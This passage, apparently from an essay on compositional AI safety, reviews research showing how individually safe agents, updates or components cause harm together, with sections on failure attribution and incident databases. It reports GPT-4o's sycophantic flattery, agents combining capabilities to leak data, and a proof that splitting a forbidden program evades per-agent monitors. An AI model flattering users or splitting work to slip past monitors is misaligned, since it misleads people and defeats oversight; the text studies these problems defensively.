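The double refund is less clear. If the designer's instructions included preventing duplicate payments, the designer did not follow them and the sceptic has found a failed component. But if the instructions asked only for a safe payment system, the only way to check the designer's work would be to wait and see whether harm occurred, and any harm would count as proof of a design failure. Blaming the design would then be correct by definition, and would not help anyone decide whether to change the filter, change the payment tool or add a third component that records past refunds.

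The label can also affect which remedies people consider. Krueger accepted Shah's point that people do assign blame for accidents, but worried that calling harms accidents suggests the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. In the Uber case, it is reasonable to blame the person who switched off the brake, but that doesn't remove the pressure that made switching it off attractive.

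An analyst can also relabel in the other direction, by finding incentives behind almost any accident and calling it structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* discusses sorting risks by whether malice, incompetence or incentives were "mostly" to blame, an approach whose value its author later came to doubt because the meaning of "mostly" is unclear and the causes are often mixed. Saying "the incentives were wrong" can be as uninformative as saying "the design was wrong" if nobody specifies whose incentives they were and what would change them.

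Coordination failures pose the hardest problem for the sceptic. The competing lenders failed to coordinate, but it may have been no one's job to coordinate them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can often do this by setting rules that bind every competitor. Competing countries have no such common authority, so they would have to create an institution or an agreement before anyone could say that it had failed.

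## How parts that pass their own checks cause harm together

A category such as "multi-agent risks" groups harms that come from interactions, but it does not explain how parts that work correctly can cause harm together. The double refund happened because a check was missing. Harm can also arise when parts supply what the others lack, influence one another's judgments, add small effects in the same direction, or all need the same scarce resource at once. Tests of single parts miss these harms for different reasons.

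### Two harmless capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. One AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it plan and act through tools, has a capability *u*₁, and another agent has a capability *u*₂. Anyone with both can obtain a third, *f*, which the rules forbid. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent can read patients' records and the other can send email outside the hospital. Together they can leak a record, which neither could do alone.

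Spera defines "can obtain" precisely using a closure operator. The operator takes a starting set of capabilities, *A*, and a list of rules, each stating that anyone with all the capabilities in a set *S* also gets those in a set *T*. The closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and, for every rule, contains *T* if it contains all of *S*. An analyst computes it in rounds, adding the results of every rule whose requirements are all present, and stops when a round adds nothing new. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

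The example has a single rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield *f*. The closures are:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, because the rule also needs *u*₂
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, because the rule also needs *u*₁
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

The two agents are therefore unsafe together, even though each is safe on its own. Spera's theorem is the general result that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one.

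The forbidden result can also take several rounds to reach. In Spera's example of a travel-booking system, one capability interprets the customer's request and another retrieves the customer's profile, including payment methods. The first leads only to flight and hotel searches and a visa check, and the second leads to nothing on its own. Together they lead to a price comparison in the second round, flight and hotel bookings in the third, and all 12 system capabilities by the fifth. If the system were forbidden to book flights, each of the two starting capabilities would still pass if checked separately.

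Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from *u* to *v* if having *u* is enough to get *v*. No such graph can reproduce the three closures above, because every path starts from a single capability. If a path leads from the pair to *f*, it begins at *u*₁ or *u*₂, and the agent with that capability could have reached *f* alone. Every such graph therefore satisfies cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), so combining two safe sets always gives a safe set. An analyst who adds an arrow from *u*₁ to *f* would wrongly classify a harmless agent as dangerous, and one who leaves it out would miss the danger from the pair.

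Spera instead uses a hypergraph, in which one link can start from several capabilities at once. An engineer can also keep the ordinary graph and add a node for "*u*₁ and *u*₂ together" that switches on only when both inputs are present. The AND gates in a fault tree work this way. The limit therefore applies only to one way of drawing dependencies. With any notation, somebody has to know about the combination before they can draw it.

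Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. In the 1970s, logicians described the same behaviour in rules with joint conditions, and security engineers have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. Spera also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem. This is too strong, because a designer could take outside email away from the second agent. But the designer cannot find out whether this is necessary by testing that agent alone, because the answer depends on what the other agent can do.

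To see how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public collections. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed two or more capabilities together (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). An automated rule identified the dependencies in the collection with the higher share. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 records by hand reached a kappa of 0.81, but Spera has not yet measured the rule's accuracy against an independent standard.

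The 42.6% figure suggests that an auditor who models agents with simple arrows would misdescribe a large share of ordinary work. It doesn't estimate how often agents combine to produce something forbidden, because a dependency can be harmless, as when a travel itinerary needs both a flight booking and a hotel booking. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and discloses a provisional patent on the paper's methods. This is a reason to want independent figures on how much the problem matters in practice, though it doesn't affect the theorem, which anyone can check quickly.

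Monitoring each agent while it runs can miss a combination too. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that anyone can split a forbidden program into two programs, neither of which computes the same thing as the original. One agent runs the first and sends its output to another agent, which runs the second. Even a monitor that recognised the forbidden program perfectly would let both halves through. The split in their proof is artificial, because the first half only encodes the input, and the second decodes it and does the forbidden work. A monitor that looked for close variants of the forbidden program might catch the second half. Detection is harder when different companies run the two agents, because neither company's monitor can see both halves.

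### Reviewers who see one another's answers

Several loan reviewers will catch more mistakes than one if they judge independently. If three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If the second and third repeat whatever the first decides, the group is right only 70% of the time, although its unanimous decisions look more trustworthy. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people treat the earlier choices they see as evidence and stop relying on their own information.

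*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents behave like this. "Interaction topology" means who sees whose output, in what order, and how the outputs are combined into one decision. The researchers created 5,760 fictional credit applications, one for every combination of values of six attributes, such as credit score, income and visa status. Four agents using the same model assessed each application, with instructions to act as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate respectively. In the sequential arrangement, each agent saw the application and all earlier assessments, and the last agent made the decision. The researchers then changed only the order of the agents.

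| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With 5,760 applications, random variation would typically move an approval rate by about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain these ranges. Elsewhere in the paper, Bajaj and colleagues give narrower ranges (67% to above 95% for the smallest model, and 14 points for models of about 70 billion parameters) without explaining the difference. Even the narrower ranges would alarm a lender. Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. When an earlier agent wrote something like "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers took it as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral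 wording of the same data.

The small model's agents agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected about 20% of errors. The large models' agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that topology has stronger effects in larger models. Their figures support this for copying but not for order, since the gap between the best and worst orders shrinks from 59 points to about 22.

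The high agreement also casts doubt on their explanation of the order effect. They write that the four roles' approval rates are much closer when each agent works alone, so the wide range must come from interaction, but they do not publish the rates for agents working alone. The first agent in a chain sees only the application, so it decides as it would alone. If the others agree with it 99.9% of the time, the chain's approval rate is almost exactly the first agent's own rate. In the large models, the roles' approval rates would then have to differ by about 20 percentage points even when the agents work alone. Testing the first agent could have predicted the outcome if the tester knew which agent would go first, though no test of a single agent could have shown that the other three reviews added almost nothing.

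The cause is harder to identify for the small model, where later agents do sometimes disagree. Changing the order changes both which agent speaks first and which makes the final decision, and either could affect the approval rate.

Bajaj and colleagues also tried a parallel arrangement, in which the four agents assessed each application separately and a fifth, the judge, made a decision from their answers. This removed the effect of order, but with the small model the system approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. When a system approves nearly everyone, approval rates barely differ between ethnic groups or age groups, so it could pass a fairness test while no longer assessing risk. The researchers trace the problem to the judge, which tended to approve whenever the recommendations conflicted. A tester could have found this by giving the judge conflicting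 recommendations, so it may be closer to an isolated failure than their argument suggests.

The larger Llama model did much better in parallel, approving about 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Bajaj and colleagues still object that agents working separately cannot improve one another's judgments, but they report no harm from this. Their title asserts that safety and fairness depend on topology, not model scale, but their results suggest that both matter. All three models date from 2024, and current models may copy one another more or less than these did.

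### Updates that each look like an improvement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's description, which the blogger lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to change its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model.

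OpenAI's explanation changed within the same week. At first the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted by a community forum user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). This sounds like an isolated failure, a poor choice of one training signal. OpenAI's later *Expanding on sycophancy* instead describes an interaction among several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

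OpenAI checked the complete model as well as the separate changes. Before a launch, the company normally runs safety checks on the new model, lets a small number of users try it, and looks at their ratings, preferences and usage. Its experts also talk to the model to catch what the tests miss, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Willison (2025), who writes about software, highlighted the term as evidence of how informal the industry's methods are. These checks did not prevent the release. Testing the combined changes is useful only if the tests measure the harm in question, and ratings from people who enjoy flattery are a poor way to detect it, especially after developers have trained the model on the same kind of rating.

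OpenAI wrote that the changes may have played a part in "tipping the scales", which suggests that small effects added up. Suppose a model becomes harmful when its score on a sycophancy scale rises above 10. It starts at 4, and each of three updates adds 3. One update brings it to 7, two to 10, and all three to 13. A tester who measured each update's effect could add them up and predict the result. Adding the effects would not work for the agents in Spera's example, because neither contributes anything to the forbidden result without the other.

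OpenAI's account does not show which pattern applied to GPT-4o, or whether the new reward alone would have caused the harm. To find out, developers would have to compare versions of the model with none of the changes, with each change alone, and with several together. They would also need a way to decide how much of the harm to attribute to each change.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for an agent's harness, the software around its model. A harness includes the agent's memory, prompts, tools and stored procedures called skills. Some harnesses update themselves after a task, for example by saving a lesson to memory, rewriting a prompt or creating a tool.

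The researchers introduce the problem with an imagined bank. One update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the accounts on file, and another adds a new account to the file. Bob can use the new account only if both updates are made, because the first gives him access to the accounts on file and the second puts the new account there. That permission isn't written in either update.

Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of updates to different parts of the harness, neither written by an attacker. For each pair, they ran the agent on a user's request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent behaved safely in the first three cases and still did its job with each update alone. They recorded a failure if the agent then did something unsafe with both updates and its recorded actions indicated that the combination was responsible.

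| Test environment | Pairs that passed the separate checks | Pairs that failed together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They also tested sets of three updates, running the agent with all eight combinations of each set. In 15 of 138 sets in AgentDojo and 3 of 578 in Agent Security Bench, the agent was safe with each update alone and with every pair, but not with all three. Checking all the pairs would have missed these failures.

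The rates do not measure how often real products fail this way, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim they do. All the pairs in AgentDojo include the same new tool, and all 60 requests are variants of one task, calculating a refund, so the 22 failures may all be instances of the same problem. Every experiment also used the same model, Qwen3-32B.

Chance could also explain some of the failures, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If it has a small probability of misbehaving in any run, some pairs will pass the first three runs and fail the fourth by luck, and a rate of 1.5% is low enough for this to matter. The researchers reduced this risk somewhat by inspecting what the agent did. Repeating each run many times would reduce it further, but they do not describe doing so. Even with these doubts, the experiments are better evidence of a harmful combination than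 OpenAI's account, because they include runs with each change alone.

The AgentDojo pairs also show why the separate checks can be weak. Each pair combined the new tool with a change to the agent's memory or prompt. If a prompt encourages an agent to make payments and a tool lets it make them, each will look harmless when tested without the other. This is another example of Spera's conjunction, with one update supplying the means and the other the motive. The two updates may also arrive months apart, and a developer who tests the whole harness after the second can still miss the problem if none of the test requests uses both.

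### Many cars and one support team

Parts can also cause harm together without exchanging information, if they depend on the same limited resource. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo explained why in a blog post that month, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a member of staff to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

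This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 20 staff can each answer two requests from cars a minute, or 40 in total. If 10 requests arrive each minute, a car seldom has to wait, and the team can still keep up if 30 arrive. But if 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another seven and a half minutes. The staff are working as fast as before, and every car is following its instructions.

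A road test with one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal the problem, because the staff would be free to answer. Nor would a test of the staff with an ordinary day's requests. Neither test shows how many cars will need help at the same moment, which depends on the size of the fleet and on events in the city. The confirmation requests made each car safer but became a source of congestion as the fleet grew. Waymo wrote that it had introduced them out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

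By Waymo's account, the power cut caused many cars to request help but did not make them fail, so this was not a common-cause failure. The account is not independent, since Waymo's own cars blocked the streets, and Waymo does not say how much of the congestion the backlog caused. But the mechanism it describes is specific enough for others to check against a record of when each request arrived and how long the answer took.

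### When safe parts do make a safe whole

Safety does carry over from the parts to the whole if engineers state what each part assumes about the others and check that those assumptions hold. This answer to Spera's theorem, called assume-guarantee reasoning, is much older than the theorem. The computer scientist Cliff Jones developed an influential version in 1983.

Each component gets a contract, made up of an assumption *A* about its surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its own behaviour. The guarantee applies only while *A* holds. To combine two components, an engineer checks that *G*₁ implies *A*₂ and that *G*₂ implies *A*₁, so that each component provides what the other relies on. The argument can avoid circularity by proceeding one step at a time. Both assumptions hold at the start, and each component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption has held. The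 guarantees therefore hold at the next step, which makes the assumptions hold there too, and so on. Finally, the engineer checks that the two guarantees together rule out the harm.

Contracts would have exposed several of the failures described so far before anyone ran the system:

| Case | What one part assumes | What the other part guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Double refund | The payment tool assumes that nobody has already paid the request | The filter guarantees only a valid order number |
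| Mars Polar Lander | The software assumes that two positive readings mean contact with the ground | The sensors guarantee no such thing while the legs unfold |
| Spera's two agents, with the hospital illustration | The agent that reads records is safe only if its partner cannot send email outside | The partner gives no such guarantee |
| Driverless taxis | A car assumes that staff will answer quickly | The staff can promise this only up to a certain number of requests |

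In every row, the guarantee is too weak to satisfy the assumption. Spera's theorem is therefore compatible with assume-guarantee reasoning. It applies to checks that label each part "safe" or "unsafe" without recording which other parts it is safe with.

Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for lists of approved agents. In one example, there is a family of numbered senders and a family of numbered receivers. Sender *i* sends the number *i* and stops. Receiver *j* runs a forbidden program if it receives the number *j*, and otherwise stops. Each agent is harmless alone, and a sender and a receiver cause harm together only if their numbers match.

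Suppose a regulator wants a list such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, so both belong on the list. Sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so they belong on it too. The list then includes both sender 1 and receiver 1, which together run the forbidden program, so no exact list can exist. The regulator could still keep a cautious list that approves every sender and no receivers, but this would exclude many harmless pairs. A better solution is to write each agent's number on its certificate. Anyone can then compare the numbers before connecting two agents, which amounts to checking a contract.

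Spera objects that assume-guarantee methods check a fixed system against a property chosen in advance, whereas AI agents keep acquiring new capabilities. Engineers can partly answer this objection by rechecking the contracts after every change, but they still have to think of the right assumption. The designers of the refund system would have had to ask whether a customer might apply twice, and if they had asked, they would probably have added the check even without a contract. Contracts are most useful when one team knows about an assumption and another team is about to break it, as happened with the lander's 40-metre rule.

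Language models are harder to check because nobody has a full specification of what they do. A guarantee has to hold for every input that the assumption allows. An engineer can confirm this for a filter that compares order numbers by reading its code. Developers of a language model have to rely on instructions in ordinary language and test results. An instruction such as "be helpful and protect confidential information" is too vague for anyone to tell whether following it would always satisfy another component's assumption.

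Tests are more precise, but they cover only the kinds of input the testers tried. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar inputs is below about 0.3%. Connecting the model to another agent changes the inputs. In the credit experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, the phrase "slightly elevated but acceptable" was reasonable for one agent to write, and no contract would have forbidden it. The harm came from how the next agent read it, and testing that agent on credit applications alone would not have included the phrase.

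Engineers could skip the contracts and analyse the whole system directly, but this can become impractical as the number of agents grows, even when each agent is simple. Franco and Gershenson construct a row of *n* simple agents that pass messages to their neighbours. Each agent follows a small fixed table, so checking one takes the same short time however long the row is. Deciding whether the whole row is safe is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows explosively as the row gets longer, though many real systems are probably easier to check.

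Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by enforcing the guarantee in the ordinary software around the model. For example, a payment tool can block a second payment for the same order regardless of the model's output. This works for any harm that someone can describe precisely enough for a program to detect, such as a duplicate payment. The sycophancy that OpenAI's update produced is hard to describe that precisely.

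## Assigning a cause after the harm has happened

A developer who investigates a harm usually wants to know what to repair, while an insurer wants to know who should pay. Finding a single broken part often answers both questions, but if several parts caused the harm together, the answers can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### One set of numbers and four answers

Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers customers' questions, and in tests it leaks private data in 1% of runs. Change A lets the agent remember earlier conversations, and change B lets it send email to outsiders. The company tests every combination and finds leaks in 2% of runs with A alone, 2% with B alone and 30% with both. It releases both changes anyway, and a customer's data leaks. With these invented figures, an investigator can compare every version of the system, which is rarely possible after a real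 incident.

| Calculation | Result in percentage points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add one change to the original agent: 2 − 1 | 1 for A, 1 for B | How much risk does this change bring if the other is absent? |
| Remove one change from the released agent: 30 − 2 | 28 for A, 28 for B | How much risk would the company avoid by withdrawing this change now? |
| Average over both orders: (1 + 28) / 2 | 14.5 for A, 14.5 for B | How can the whole increase be divided between the changes? |
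| Subtract the separate effects: 30 − 2 − 2 + 1 | 27 for the pair | How much of the increase exists only because both changes are present? |

The total increase is 29 points. The two changes account for a combined 2 points when the investigator adds each one alone, and 56 points, almost twice the total, when the investigator removes each one alone. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out the 27 points due to the interaction between the changes, and the second counts them twice.

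The third calculation gives the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players achieves together. The investigator lists every order in which the changes could have occurred and notes how much each one adds to the risk. If A comes first, it adds 1 point and B then adds 28. If B comes first, the figures are reversed. Each change's share is the average amount it adds across all the orders. The shares always add up to the total, and changes with identical effects get identical shares. If A alone had raised the risk to 10%, its share would have been 18.5 points and B's 10.5.

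This makes the Shapley value attractive for splitting a bill, but it is a poor guide to repairs because nothing the company can do to either change would alter the risk by 14.5 points. Calculating it also requires a measurement for every combination of changes, which means 1,024 versions of the system for ten changes and more than a million for twenty.

The size of an interaction depends on what the investigator expected without one. If each of two changes alone doubles a risk from 1% to 2%, an investigator who adds the effects expects a risk of 3% with both changes, while one who multiplies them expects 4%. A result of 30% is far above both, but a result of 4% would count as an interaction only for the investigator who adds.

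The investigator can also ask what caused the one leak that occurred. If neither change ever prevents a leak, about 20 of the 300 leaks in every 1,000 runs with both changes would have happened without A. A therefore passes the but-for test in about 280 of the 300 cases, or 93%, and so does B. The investigator could correctly tell the customer that A very probably caused the leak, and could say the same of B.

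People often blame whatever changed last. If A had been running for a year and B was added yesterday, the risk would have risen by 28 points overnight, and most engineers would call B the cause. If the company had released the changes in the opposite order, they would have blamed A for the same leak in an identical system. None of the calculations identifies "the" cause, because that phrase doesn't specify what the investigator is comparing the released system with.

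### When either cause was enough

The but-for test fails in a different way when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two agents email the same confidential file to the same outsider. If either had not sent it, the outsider would still have received it from the other. Under the test, neither agent caused the leak, even though their emails leaked the file.

Here the risk is 0% with neither agent and 100% with either or both. Adding one agent when neither is present raises the risk by 100 percentage points, but removing one when both are present doesn't lower it. The Shapley value assigns 50 points to each agent. The interaction term is −100 because the second agent adds no risk once the first is present. A developer who switches off one of the two agents, sees no improvement and switches it back on may conclude that it was harmless. Repeating the test with the other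 agent would then make both seem harmless.

Lawyers sometimes deal with such cases by asking whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each agent passes this test because the agent and an outsider who can receive email together form a sufficient set. Each of the four funds in the earlier market crash also passes, because any three sales were enough. The test finds the causes that the but-for test misses, but it doesn't rank them and can produce a long list.

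### Looking for the decisive error

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers have to read through the log and work out what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether a language model could do this for them. They define the target, which they call the decisive error, for teams whose members act one at a time:

1. Take a failed run and choose a step where an agent made a mistake.
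2. Leave everything before that step unchanged.
3. Replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later steps so that they follow correctly.
4. If the team would now succeed, the mistake is decisive.
5. If several mistakes are decisive, choose the earliest.

The first four steps are a but-for test, and the fifth breaks ties. The third step makes the test easy to pass. If the imagined correction also corrects every later action, then fixing even a trivial early mistake turns a failure into a success, so someone applying the test literally would nearly always choose the first mistake in the log. The experts who labelled the logs seem to have worked differently, since Zhang and colleagues write that annotators have to pick out the most severe mistakes, which can be far from the first.

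The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on practical questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed these until they all agreed. The researchers then asked language models to identify the agent and step from the logs. The models read each log whole, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

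Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the step where the failure occurred, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may send many messages in one run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. A developer who learns only that "the web agent" was responsible may still have to read dozens of its messages.

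Later methods do better. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) borrowed a technique for finding faults in ordinary programs. They run the failed task several more times, use a language model to turn each log into a list of actions and results, and look for actions that are common in failures and rare in successes. One standard measure, the Jaccard score, divides the number of failed runs that contain an action by the number of runs that failed, contain the action, or both. If a bad web search appears in all three failed runs and neither of two successful ones, it scores 3/3, or 1. Opening the browser, which happens in all five runs, scores 3/5. They designed a more elaborate formula for agents and named the right step in 29.35% of the Who&When runs.

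Scores of this kind measure association, so they can pick out consequences of a failure as well as its causes. For example, an apology to the user might appear in every failed run and no successful one. The scores also rate each action separately. If two actions are dangerous only together, both would look suspicious, but the developer couldn't learn from the scores that removing either one is enough to prevent the failure.

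In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model draw a graph of which steps depended on which, then estimate how the outcome would change if particular steps were corrected. Across six models, the method identifies the right step in an average of 44.8% of the 126 runs by automatically generated teams and 20.7% of the 58 runs by hand-built teams, or about 37% of all runs. The hand-built teams' logs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the automatically generated teams. The method uses the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

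DCFA corrects the log step by step from the beginning and scores each step by how much correcting it improves the estimated outcome. The scores therefore depend on the order of events. If A and B from the leak example were successive steps, correcting A would lower the risk from 30% to 2%, and correcting B as well would lower it to 1%, so A would score 28 points and B would score 1. With two sufficient causes, correcting the first would not lower the risk, and the second would get the whole score. A Shapley calculation avoids this dependence by averaging over the possible orders.

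The choice of rule can change which step is blamed, as in one of the logs. A team of agents had to find the character missing from a short Unlambda program. At step 8, the web agent brought back incomplete definitions of the language's symbols. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking, and at step 12 an assistant made up an answer from them. Under DCFA, the blame falls on step 12, on the grounds that correcting either earlier step would have helped but not completely solved the problem. Under the definition in Zhang and colleagues, there is also a good case for blaming step 8, because complete definitions followed by correct reasoning would have given the right answer.

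*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, 81.0% for the agent and 63.3% for the step. The researchers trained a model for this task and tested it on a different collection of failures, so their results are not directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Test data | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | Who&When, all runs | 14.2% |
| Ge and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 29.4% |
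| DCFA, average of six models | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 44.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Who&When, hand-built teams | 20.7% |
| ASCon | Another collection, with automated labels | 63.3% |

The labels in that collection were produced automatically, by replaying runs with corrections and by planting faults in them. When one fault is planted in a run that would otherwise have succeeded, the failure has a single cause. High accuracy on such data shows that a model can find an isolated failure, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can diagnose failures that arose from several ordinary actions.

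### Experts who choose different steps

All these benchmarks count an answer as wrong if it differs from the one in the answer key. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that several answers can be right, because experts disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, and so blame the decision to start coding. Another may find that decision acceptable and blame a later bug.

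Three specialists, with between five and more than ten years of experience, reviewed 289 failed runs. Each worked alone, with no requirement to reach a consensus, marking every step that helped cause the failure and describing what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one specialist marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between pairs of specialists reached about 60%.

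These figures are good evidence that the single labels in Who&When hide a lot of disagreement, but weaker evidence that all the specialists were right. Some steps that only one person marked may have been marked by mistake, and the researchers did not rerun the tasks to see whether the suggested corrections would have worked. Specialists can also agree about what happened and still mark different steps. If one marks only a false statement and another also marks the five later steps that relied on it, their marks differ on five of the six steps.

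In and colleagues rank the steps by how many specialists marked them and use language models to produce a similar ranking. They run each model on the log three times and put the steps it marks most often at the top. A score of 1 means a perfect match over the first five places. Their best model scored 0.44 on the hand-built teams' runs, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the automatically generated teams' runs, where random guessing scored 0.31.

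They conclude from this that the poor results on Who&When came from the benchmark's assumption of one right answer, not from any weakness in the models. Their data don't establish this, because their measure gives partial credit for a list of plausible steps, so scores would probably have risen even if the models were no better than before. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the same answers to the same logs both ways. Their practical advice, that a developer should begin with the steps everyone blames and treat the others as suggestions, is better supported.

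Sometimes people disagree about where to put the blame, and sometimes there is no good place to put it. In 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, used the term "diffuse causation" for harm whose causes are spread so widely that no single agent or action accounts for it. In an adapted version of the earlier sycophancy scale example, a model starts at 4 and becomes harmful above 10. Five updates each add 2, so it ends at 14. Removing any one update would still leave it at 12, which is harmful, so no update passes the but-for test. To prevent the harm, the developer would have to withdraw two updates, and any two would do.

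In a case like this, no step meets the definition of a decisive error, because no single correction would prevent the harm. DCFA's fallback is to choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most, but the five updates are equal, so the choice would be arbitrary. An investigator can still report that the updates together raised the score by 10 and that the safe limit allows three of them.

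*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how a small error, such as an invented fact or a message sent to the wrong agent, can pass through many rounds of conversation until nobody can easily tell where it began. The problem there is a lack of evidence, since the failure does have an initial error. When causation is diffuse, even a complete log would not help because there is no initial error to find, and an investigator who keeps looking for one will eventually blame something that made very little difference.

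### What incident databases record as a cause

People who collect incidents from news reports have much less information than a developer with a log. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduces a way to record technical causes in the AI Incident Database, which CSET's researchers also used to derive their mechanisms of harm. The scheme is called GMF, for goals, methods and failures. An annotator notes what the AI system was for, such as translation, then how it worked, and finally what technical faults may have led to the harm, such as training data that did not represent the people affected.

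Incident reports usually state the AI system's goal but seldom its method or the technical cause of the failure. Annotators fill the gaps by drawing on their own expertise and looking up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. They attach the passages that support each label, explain their reasoning, and mark the label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, annotators recorded an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes per incident, and marked 51% of all labels as "potential".

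An average of nearly four causes per incident does not show that most AI harms are system failures, because GMF does not record how the causes are related. Four labels might describe four faults that all had to occur together, or four competing guesses about one fault. The second reading must often be correct, given how many labels are uncertain. Annotators also see the labels given to earlier incidents, so the labels are not independent. If a translation error was once blamed on poor training data, the next annotator of a translation error will see that label and may well repeat it.

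GMF covers only technical causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Kevin Paeth and other editors of the database, notes that this excludes incidents with no technical failing, including deliberate misuse and some harms to society as a whole. At the time, the database held more than 750 incidents, 188 of them with GMF labels. Counts of causes in those 188 are therefore skewed towards faults inside AI systems and away from system failures in which every component worked.

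One of the editors' examples is a report that YouTube's recommendations showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It may be that no individual viewer was obviously harmed and that the recommender did exactly what its designers intended. Any damage appeared only across a large population. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse. They also note that the information needed to apply the but-for test to an AI system may no longer exist, since the company may never have kept the relevant logs.

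The database also has a CSET scheme for classifying the harm, for example as physical injury or financial loss. The scheme's designers revised the definitions, added examples and asked annotators more specific questions. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people bring their own culture and experience to the task. Annotators might agree more or less about causes than about kinds of harm, but classifying causes has an added difficulty because reports often omit them.

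### Agreement that comes from a rule

A project can get much more consistent labels by telling annotators which cause to choose. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* for 253 reports of AI agents that caused harm or carried out an attacker's wishes. Their project, ROGUE-AI, assigns each incident one root cause. If a report names several, the coders choose the one closest to the agent's decision. For instance, if an agent deletes the wrong database after receiving an unclear task, the coders record "wrong target" as the root cause and don't count the unclear task.

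The two main coders were language models from different companies, and a third model settled their disagreements. The two agreed well, with a kappa between 0.65 and 0.88 depending on what they were labelling. The third model settled at least one label in 134 of the incidents. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with the final root cause for each.

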